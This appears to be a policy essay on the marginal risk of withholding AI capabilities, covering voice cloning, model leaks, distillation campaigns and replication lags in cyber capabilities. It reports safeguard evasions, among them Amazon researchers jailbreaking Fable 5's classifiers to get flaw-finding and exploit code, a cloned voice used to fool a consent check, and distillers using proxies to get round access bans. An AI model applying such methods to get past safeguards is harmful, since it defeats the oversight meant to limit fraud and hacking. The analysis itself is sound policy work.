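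Victims often couldn't supply that information anyway. Someone who gets a call from a sobbing "grandson" may have heard a clone, a human actor, or a stranger on a bad line. Criminals were running this scam long before AI could imitate voices, so a rise in losses does not show that cloning caused it. Many victims also never report the scam, because they are embarrassed or don't expect to get their money back.

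Even when a voice is confirmed to be a clone, it's rarely possible to tell which software made it. OpenAI could look for its watermark in a recording of the call, but few people record their calls, and a person running an open model can usually leave a watermark out. So the figures can't show how much fraud uses ElevenLabs, how much uses open models, or how much more there would have been if OpenAI had released Voice Engine to everyone in 2024.

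Tests of the services themselves give a better idea of what a fraudster could easily get. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a review of six voice-cloning companies. Four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, had no technical means of ensuring that a speaker had consented. Users only had to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had done more to make misuse difficult.

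The review did not measure how often people abused these services, but it shows that in 2025 a fraudster with no technical skill could already clone a voice from audio found online, using an ordinary commercial website. That ability belongs in the baseline for a developer judging marginal risk at that time. One more unrestricted service of the same quality would have added little for someone already looking for such a tool.

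### What one company's restraint can still do

Withholding voice cloning does more to stop people who would not go looking for it. Grok's editing feature showed that many users will try an abusive tool once it appears in a product they already use. If ChatGPT had offered a cloning button, pupils who wanted to humiliate a teacher or people angry with a former partner might have used it. Few of them would pay for a specialised service or install an open model. OpenAI avoids offering cloning to them by restricting it to approved businesses.

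The restriction also limits what people can combine with a cloned voice. In September 2026 OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-Live-1, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* also lists custom voices and telephone support among its features. Together these could let one system hold thousands of conversations in a stolen voice. Someone using Qwen3-TTS would have to connect the voice to a conversational model and a telephone service, which a skilled criminal could do but many others could not. The restriction will matter less as competitors sell the same combination. xAI already lets customers use a cloned voice in its conversational agents.

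Common substitutes can weaken a company's safeguards as well as its reasons for withholding. A fraudster could use an open model to clone a victim's voice, generate OpenAI's consent sentence, and submit it as proof of permission. The matching check might then pass, because both recordings would sound like the victim. OpenAI's vetting of customers is a better defence, because a business relationship is harder to fake with an open model.

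Withholding voice cloning can also keep a developer's own product from being used for fraud. This helps the company avoid lawsuits and bad publicity whatever its rivals do, but the public benefits only if some would-be fraudsters give up instead of switching to another tool.

Lastly, OpenAI hoped that its preview would prompt society to prepare. It began demonstrating the technology to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023, and in March 2024 it urged institutions to stop using voices as a security check for bank accounts. Banks needed that warning, but withholding Voice Engine gave them hardly any extra time to act on it. ElevenLabs had been selling cloned voices for more than a year, and criminals could already use those to try to fool a bank's telephone system.

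The warning also took effect slowly. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity.

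## How copies come about and how long they take

Releasing a model can help others copy it, so a quick copy doesn't show that withholding the original would have been useless. Suppose a developer offers a new model through a public service, and five months later a rival publishes a model that does the same things. The rival may have trained its model on the service's answers. If the developer had withheld the original, the rival wouldn't have had those answers, and the copy might have taken another year.

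### Five routes to a copy

A rival can reach a capability in roughly five ways, and many copies combine several of them.

| Route | What the copier uses from the first developer | What might have slowed the copier |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Nothing | Nothing the first developer controls |
| Rebuilding from a published method | A paper, code or training settings | Publishing less |
| A leak | The weights | Better security, or fewer recipients |
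| Distillation | Large numbers of the model's outputs | Fewer users, or blocking the copiers |
| Learning that it is possible | An announcement or demonstration | Silence |

A copy shows that the first developer could not have prevented it only if the copiers worked out how to build it on their own. Even OpenGPT-2, an independent replication of GPT-2, relied on OpenAI's description of GPT-2's training data, so OpenAI could probably have delayed it by publishing less.

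Copying is hardest to prevent when it starts from the knowledge that something is possible. Research teams divide their time and computing power among ideas that mostly fail, and they learn from a rival's success which idea deserves more of both. A developer can withhold this information only by keeping quiet about its system, but then it can't warn the people who need to prepare.

### The leak of LLaMA

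Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. To prevent misuse, it licensed the models for research only and sent the weights to approved applicants. About a week later, somebody posted the weights for download on the message board 4chan.

Other researchers also copied LLaMA by a slower route, which gives some idea of how much sooner the leak ended Meta's restriction. Meta had described its training method in a paper and had used only publicly available data. In April a group led by the company Together rebuilt the data from that description. Researchers at Berkeley, who wanted a version free of Meta's licence terms, used the data to train OpenLLaMA, and by June they had published a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the leak, Meta's restriction might have lasted three or four months for the smaller models. The largest OpenLLaMA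 model had 13 billion parameters, so the largest LLaMA might have stayed out of public reach for longer.

The leak also made other copies easier. In March, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600 and followed instructions much better than LLaMA. Anyone with the leaked weights could now use the same method, though the researchers themselves had not needed the leak.

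In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. It argued that openness was good for innovation and safety, and did not cite the leak as its reason.

### Hidden reasoning and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, but users saw only a summary. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI said it had made this choice after weighing user experience, competitive advantage, and the possibility of monitoring the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation. The decision bears on replication because the hidden reasoning is the text a rival would most want to distil, although misuse was not OpenAI's main concern.

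On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, with its weights, its visible reasoning and a paper on the method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag at 130 days. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. In a preliminary model, R1-Zero, this training alone raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. Within days, a group at Berkeley used the same method to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle for about $30.

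Those results show that the method works, but not how DeepSeek arrived at it. OpenAI had already announced that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning worked and that more of it helped, so DeepSeek knew the approach was promising. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other abilities from American models, and had used the results to train R1 and V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek had denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

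R1's headline scores also overstated how good a copy it was. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared models on unusual machine-learning problems and found that R1 did not catch up with o1-preview. Eleven months after o1 first appeared, open models had still not matched it on those problems.

On 31 January 2025, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to show the models' reasoning in more detail and credited R1 with changing the company's mind. OpenAI introduced longer summaries on 6 February. Altman had confirmed a rival's influence, which observers had mostly inferred from the timing in the cases of GPT-2 and DALL·E 2.

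But OpenAI did not show the full reasoning, because competitors could then distil it, as its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, explained in the same session. R1 had strengthened the case for showing users more, since OpenAI's summaries looked meagre to people who had read R1's reasoning. It had done much less to weaken the competitive reason for secrecy, because OpenAI's newer models might still produce reasoning worth copying.

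### Allegations of distillation in 2026

Distillation is often legitimate. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to give customers faster, cheaper models, and that academics commonly distil companies' models for research. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil another provider's models, against its terms, to build a rival.

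In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek and others that month in a memo to Congress that Mahmood described in testimony.

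Distillers can collect reasoning and grades from a model as well as finished answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a completed response, which makes good training material for a reasoning model. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could be used as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

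None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. The dispute grew in July, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model partly from the outputs of Claude Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in just 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quoted researchers who objected that the officials had shown no evidence.

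Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, but not to every form of the accusation. Fable was also briefly available in June, before the government order shut it down. And a company can add distilled examples late in training, or take them from older models. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce (2026) also pointed to the short interval and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

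In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. China's foreign ministry rejected this as a smear. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that the ministry had not disputed the details and that, as far as was publicly known, the companies hadn't either.

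The evidence of some distillation is fairly strong, at least if Anthropic describes its records accurately. It is far less clear how much the copies gained from it. Anthropic claimed that Chinese developers' advances "depend in significant part" on American models, but it published no measurement, and it used the claim to argue for export controls it already supported. A good test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled examples, but only the accused companies could do that.

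The allegations are a reason, though, to doubt that withheld models will be copied the way *released* ones are. The distillers used proxy services to get round Anthropic's ban on customers in China. They would have found it much harder to distill a model that only 50 vetted partners could reach, and could not have distilled one that never left the company.

### Deep research and its imitators

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. Google already had a product of the same name. Within a day of OpenAI's launch, a team at Hugging Face had built an open version. It answered about 55 percent of questions correctly on GAIA, a test that requires browsing and several steps of reasoning, compared with 67 percent for OpenAI's.

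A demonstration can encourage this sort of copying even when it reveals little about the method. Hugging Face's team had no access to OpenAI's code, but they knew that the product existed and that people wanted it. They copied the program around the model by combining their own framework for AI agents with browsing tools from Microsoft. They still depended on OpenAI for the model itself, using o1 because it worked best of those they tried.

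On 25 February, OpenAI published a safety report on deep research and said it would not yet offer the underlying model in its API, which other companies use to build on its models. It first wanted to better understand how AI could be used for persuasion, including messages tailored to individuals. It admitted that the model was too slow and expensive for mass disinformation.

OpenAI kept the model out of the API for this reason even though the imitations were already public. That was defensible, because the GAIA scores measured only how well each system found facts, and nobody had shown that the open versions wrote as persuasively. But a propagandist could already get o1 through the same API and connect it to Hugging Face's free program.

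OpenAI added deep research models to the API in late June. By then several open versions existed, and in April OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked most closely under its safety policy. Either of these could explain the API release, and so could customer demand.

### From two years to a few months

Replicating GPT-3 took a long time by later standards. OpenAI described the model in May 2020 and offered it only through a service. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, found that two years passed before anyone published a successful, deliberate replication. Meta did so with OPT-175B, the largest of its OPT models, which it gave only to researchers who applied. Cottier identified computing power as the main obstacle, followed by engineering expertise. Most of the comparable models he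 studied came from groups trying to improve on GPT-3 instead of duplicating it.

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind closed ones. In October 2025, after it began combining many tests into a single index, it estimated an average lag of three months. By May 2026, its estimate was four months for models released since January.

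The last two figures are too close to establish a trend. Epoch scored Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 151.6 on its index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range is wider than the eight-point average gap between open and closed models, although some of the uncertainty probably affects all models alike.

Raschka used a different index. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a public closed model had first reached the same score.

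| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 175 |

An open model's lag is smallest on the day it is released, because the model does not change afterward. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at release and had grown to 93 days by 3 December 2026, 29 days later.

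Estimates of how far open models lag can double depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with mostly secret questions. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would inflate their models' scores. The secret tests may instead understate what open models can do, since testers often run them through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. The analysis also found that the gap had grown since R1, which the Epoch estimates hardly show.

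These studies all start with a capability that open models have now reached and identify when closed models first had it. A developer with a new capability needs to know how long its own lead will last, but the data leave out capabilities that nobody has yet copied. A kind of capability that is unusually hard to copy will therefore not count towards the average until somebody copies it.

Published figures for the replication lag count from a closed model's public release. Developers often have models in private use for weeks or months before that, so the full lag from the capability's first appearance is longer. A copy that ordinary users can run at home can also take longer to appear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises its 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within about a year.

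### The lag in cyber capabilities

The lag in a dangerous capability may be longer or shorter than the lag in general scores. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concluded that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

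AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate problems, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, and each model had five attempts at each problem. On these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The second was a set of simulated networks. In the main one, a full attack took 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

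The result for separate problems is more reliable than the result for networks, because AISI had many more problems than networks to test models on. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, independently found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities matched those of the same February model, Claude Opus 4.6. On the networks, a model may stall because it can't hack the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan, and AISI could not always tell which. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

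The range of four to seven months applies only to GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, was five months behind on the separate problems, but on the main network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not the best even when released. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of either open model, so a determined attacker might do somewhat better. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus.

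AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps that closed models had made in April. In October, Epoch found a wider gap, of six to seven months, by comparing GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, with earlier closed models (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GLM-5.3's score at 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), but cautioned that some scores came from only a few tests. Anthropic researchers had already judged in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

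AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders. This is accurate only if defenders can use the closed model from the start. If a company keeps the model to itself for the first three months of the six-month gap, defenders have only three months to prepare with it.

### How long until the first copy?

Adding rivals shortens the average wait for the first copy, even if none of them gets any better. Suppose, as a simple model, that each rival succeeds at a constant rate of 0.05 a month. One rival then takes 1 / 0.05 = 20 months on average. If four rivals work independently, their combined rate is 0.2 a month, and the first of them succeeds after 5 months on average.

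As a first approximation, withholding helps if defenders need less time than that. But the average hides a wide spread. With *n* rivals, each succeeding at a rate *λ*, the chance that nobody has succeeded after *t* months is

e^(−*nλt*).

| Months defenders need | No copy yet, one rival | No copy yet, four rivals | No copy yet, ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 55% | 22% |
| 6 | 74% | 30% | 5% |
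| 12 | 55% | 9% | Less than 1% |

With four rivals, the average wait for a copy is five months. Defenders who need five months for repairs have only a 37 percent chance of getting all of that time, but any repairs they finish before a copy arrives are still useful. On average they get 3.2 months, enough to finish 63 percent of the repairs if they work at a steady pace. So withholding can be worthwhile even when a copy will probably arrive before they finish.

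The average wait for a copy also depends on the route rivals take. Suppose half of the combined rate of 0.2 comes from the chance to distil the developer's public service. If the developer withholds the model, the rate falls to 0.1 and the average wait doubles to ten months. Someone who saw a copy five months after a public release and assumed that withholding would have gained five months would have underestimated the gain by half. An announcement shortens the wait if it leads rivals to try harder. If each of the four rivals' rates rises to 0.08, the average wait falls to about three months.

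The model's least realistic assumption is its constant rate, which implies that a rival two years into the work is no closer to a copy than one that began yesterday. In practice a copy is less likely in the first weeks than the table shows and more likely later, which helps defenders who can work quickly. Rivals are also not independent, because they read the same papers, hire from the same pool and may be waiting for the same chips. Four laboratories may therefore produce the first copy only as soon as two or three independent ones would, and a developer that multiplies one rival's rate by the number of rivals will expect it too soon.

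### How often people find the same flaw

Governments have faced a similar decision for decades. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can keep it secret and use it for spying, or tell the maker, who will fix it. Keeping it secret is more dangerous if someone else is likely to find the same flaw, so researchers have tried to measure how often that happens.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret software flaws from a private group that had developed ways to exploit them. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of such a collection in a year. But in *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that a second person finds 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year. They studied more than 4,000 flaws in software such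 as Firefox, Chrome and Android.

The studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. RAND could count only the rediscoveries that became public, so it would have missed a foreign agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular programs whose makers often paid people to report flaws, so many people were searching the same code.

In the waiting-time model, RAND's estimate corresponds to a combined rate of about 0.005 a month, and Herr, Schneier and Morris's to between 0.014 and 0.019. Even the highest of these rates is less than a tenth of the rate for the four hypothetical rivals. So in 2017 a particular flaw could easily stay secret for years, whereas AI developers now reproduce one another's general capabilities within months.

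Those rates are probably too low for flaws that AI finds. Both studies measured human researchers, who have different habits and look in different places. Once several groups can run similar models over the same code, they are likely to find many of the same flaws quickly.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix. Firefox's developers publish code changes before the updated browser reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave such changes to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Defenders therefore need enough time for users to install the fix, while an attacker with an open-weight model can start work as soon as the fix is published.

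## Is a partial copy enough? Claude Mythos and the models that followed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected companies used the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic was trying to give defenders a head start of several months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the programme's free usage credits at up to $100 million.

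Anthropic also set a condition for ending the restriction. It said in June that it had hoped from the start to offer models of this class to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. That condition depended on Anthropic's own work, so a rival's release could not meet it. But a rival could end the head start by releasing a model that let attackers find and exploit the same flaws. Over the next eight months, several models matched some of Mythos Preview's capabilities, and how much this mattered depended on which capabilities they matched.

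### GPT-5.5, three weeks later

On 30 April AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could already use. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's main 32-step simulated network in two of ten runs. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, had done so in three of ten. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of hacking puzzles. Axios concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

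The comparison was unfair to Mythos Preview, because AISI had tested an early version. Anthropic's partners had a stronger version from the first day, according to Epoch. In May AISI tested that version too, and Shah (2026) reported the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

| Model | Main network completed | Second network completed |
|---|---|---|
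| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Even six successes against two could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about one such comparison in six. Results from the second network and from other kinds of tests make luck less likely. Epoch AI combined about fifteen such tests, most of which measure how well a model can build attacks, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Many of the first comparisons had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so they could hardly show a real difference.

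GPT-5.5 was therefore a good copy of Claude Mythos on simulated networks and puzzles, but a poorer one at building attacks on real software. It was also a closed model, and Axios noted in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities only to vetted researchers, governments and companies. A criminal using the public version thus had less access to those abilities than AISI's testers did.

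GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe, as sceptics pointed out, but this is weak evidence about what an unrestricted release of Mythos Preview would have done. GPT-5.5 was worse at turning a flaw into a break-in, and it came with safeguards.

### Recognising a flaw in a few lines of code

A more radical objection was that small, cheap models could already do the same work. It came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had featured in its announcement, cut out the relevant code, and asked other models whether anything was wrong with it.

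The best-known result concerns a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. Mythos Preview had found the flaw and built a working attack on it without human help. All eight models Fort tested spotted it, including the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which cost 11 cents per million tokens. Most of the eight were open-weight, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is closed.

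The models did much worse on the subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. Fort had also given the models hints about what to consider.

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a test because a reader had shown one of the small models the *repaired* FreeBSD code and the model had still reported a flaw. Fort ran six models on the repaired code three times each, and they gave a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. This makes the eight-out-of-eight result much weaker evidence, because a program that called all code dangerous would also have scored eight out of eight.

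False alarms matter more as the amount of code grows. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code), and ten of them have serious flaws. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others produces about 500 false alarms, so someone has to check about 50 reports to find each real flaw.

Fort acknowledged most of these limits. He described his results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve when searching a whole program, and he did not deny that Mythos Preview was highly capable. He argued that the system around a model matters more than the model, since a good system can narrow the search and filter out false alarms. AISLE sells such a system and can run it on any company's models, so it gains if customers believe this. That is a reason to examine the test's design closely, which Fort made easier by publishing the full transcripts.

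### Finding the flaw unaided

Semgrep, another company that sells tools for checking code, tested models on the same two flaws without the hints. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, with a simple request to find the vulnerability. Three were leading closed models of the time (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Semgrep classed the other two, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, as open source. Each model had eight attempts at each file.

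None of the 80 attempts produced a complete and correct finding. On the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 got to the right function seven times, but each time it named a different one first. GPT-5.4 named the right function first in two of its eight attempts. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw every time.

Semgrep then gave the models only the flawed function, which is closer to what Fort had done. The three closed models now recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts, though without working out every detail. The OpenBSD flaw remained hard to identify. Opus 4.6 described it fully in one of eight attempts, and Gemini missed it every time. In one attempt, DeepSeek's model mentioned each part of the problem but concluded that the code was safe.

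So most of the difficulty lay in knowing where to look, and Fort's test had removed that difficulty. Semgrep's test, by contrast, may understate what older models can do, because it gave them only eight attempts with a simple request, whereas Anthropic had let Mythos Preview check its guesses by running the software. Semgrep itself said that a model costing a tenth as much can make sense even if it needs ten attempts. The results also suited Semgrep's business, since the models did better when conventional software first picked out promising places in the code.

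AISLE's work on real software is better evidence for Fort's view. The company says that since mid-2025 it has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. It found all 12 of the flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. It did this before Mythos Preview existed, using models from several companies, though experts had spent a year building the system around the models.

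The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data between computers, had a similar experience. They had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. But Epoch reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

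Epoch concluded in June that earlier models had already been very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. No test available then could measure the difference properly.

### Turning a flaw into an attack

Exploiting a flaw means using it to do something an attacker wants, such as taking control of a machine. Fort asked his models to reason about this but did not have them build or run anything. He also described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome in its FreeBSD attack and asked how they would deal with it. None found the same solution. Several proposed others that Fort thought plausible, but nobody tested them. He accepted that Mythos Preview stood apart in this kind of inventive engineering.

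| Ability | Older or open models, spring 2026 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code | Good on the easier flaw, poor on the harder one, many false alarms | Good, with few false alarms |
| Finding a flaw unaided | Good inside an expert system, unreliable with a simple request | Good, but the size of its lead is unclear |
| Building an attack that takes control | Rarely managed it | Often managed it |

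Attackers who start from a published fix, as in the Firefox experiment, can skip the first two abilities. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known Windows flaw, Axios reported. So building attacks was the ability that criminals could least easily get elsewhere, and as of April no cheap model had replicated it.

Defenders mostly need to find flaws and repair them. An organisation outside Project Glasswing could already do much of that with a model it could buy or download, so the restriction hurt defenders less than it first appears. It still hindered them, because building an attack is also the surest way to check that a suspected flaw is real. Fort also worried that organisations would put off using the tools they had if they believed only a secret model would do.

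### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. It justified the release by citing the model's new safeguards, which it called "robust enough for a general release". It did not argue that GPT-5.5 or any other model had made the restriction pointless. Competition may have made Anthropic keener to release the model quickly, but its stated reason matches the condition it had set in April.

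The main safeguards are classifiers that divert risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though the testers had not tried to get round them. Outsiders separately spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so for a reward. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, but AISI made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

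Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate suspicious use. It reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

The withholding that began in April therefore continued after Fable 5's release. The public got a model that was better at programming and research, while the hacking ability stayed with the vetted partners who received Claude Mythos 5. If a developer can separate a dangerous ability from the useful ones, it no longer has to withhold the whole model, so it has less reason to care whether a rival has copied all of it.

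### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to shut down both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published by Politico, reconstructs the government's side from anonymous officials' accounts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on 11 June. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering the administration's request for feedback, according to someone familiar with Amazon's discussions. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, in several tense calls with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. They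 had come to doubt that the safeguards were as secure as Anthropic had suggested.

A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to these concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). By this account, the government was reacting to the company's conduct as well as to the flaw in its safeguards. The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted, so outsiders could not check the legal reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

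In its defence, Anthropic argued in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the ability in the report was "widely available from other models", including GPT-5.5. The company tested this over the next two weeks and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and eight models, some of them much weaker than Fable 5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

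In April AISLE had made much the same argument against Anthropic, that cheaper models could find the flaws Mythos Preview had found. Both versions of the argument leave doubt about whether the weaker models could have found the flaws unaided. Anthropic did not explain how much of the relevant code it had shown them or how many false alarms they raised. If it pointed them to the flawed code, its test shows only that they could recognise the flaws.

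However, this matters less for judging Amazon's discovery than it did in April. The question was whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new, and the attack code is good evidence that it did not. If a weak model can write the same code, a criminal doesn't need to trick Fable 5 into writing it.

The comparison covered only the weak outputs Amazon had obtained, so it could not show what else someone might get out of Fable 5 by the same method. Officials had reason to ask, having just learned that the safeguards could fail. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow. It said it had deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless work as a safety margin, and that Amazon's researchers had unlocked some of that work but none of the dangerous abilities. The company added that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and considered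 both extraordinarily strong.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, more staff for joint testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Because Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards by then, the government's decision to lift the order does not show that it accepted Anthropic's argument about other models.

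Anthropic and several of its partners then began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what the user could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can learn it. The first criterion measures marginal risk, with weaker AI models counted among the existing tools.

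### Kimi K3, a third of the marks

The order had just shown that a closed model can be switched off, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. The next test of the restriction came in July, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service and announced that it would publish the weights by the end of the month. AISI and CAISI tested the model together before then.

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test called ExploitBench, while leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and measured how far the model got towards a full attack.

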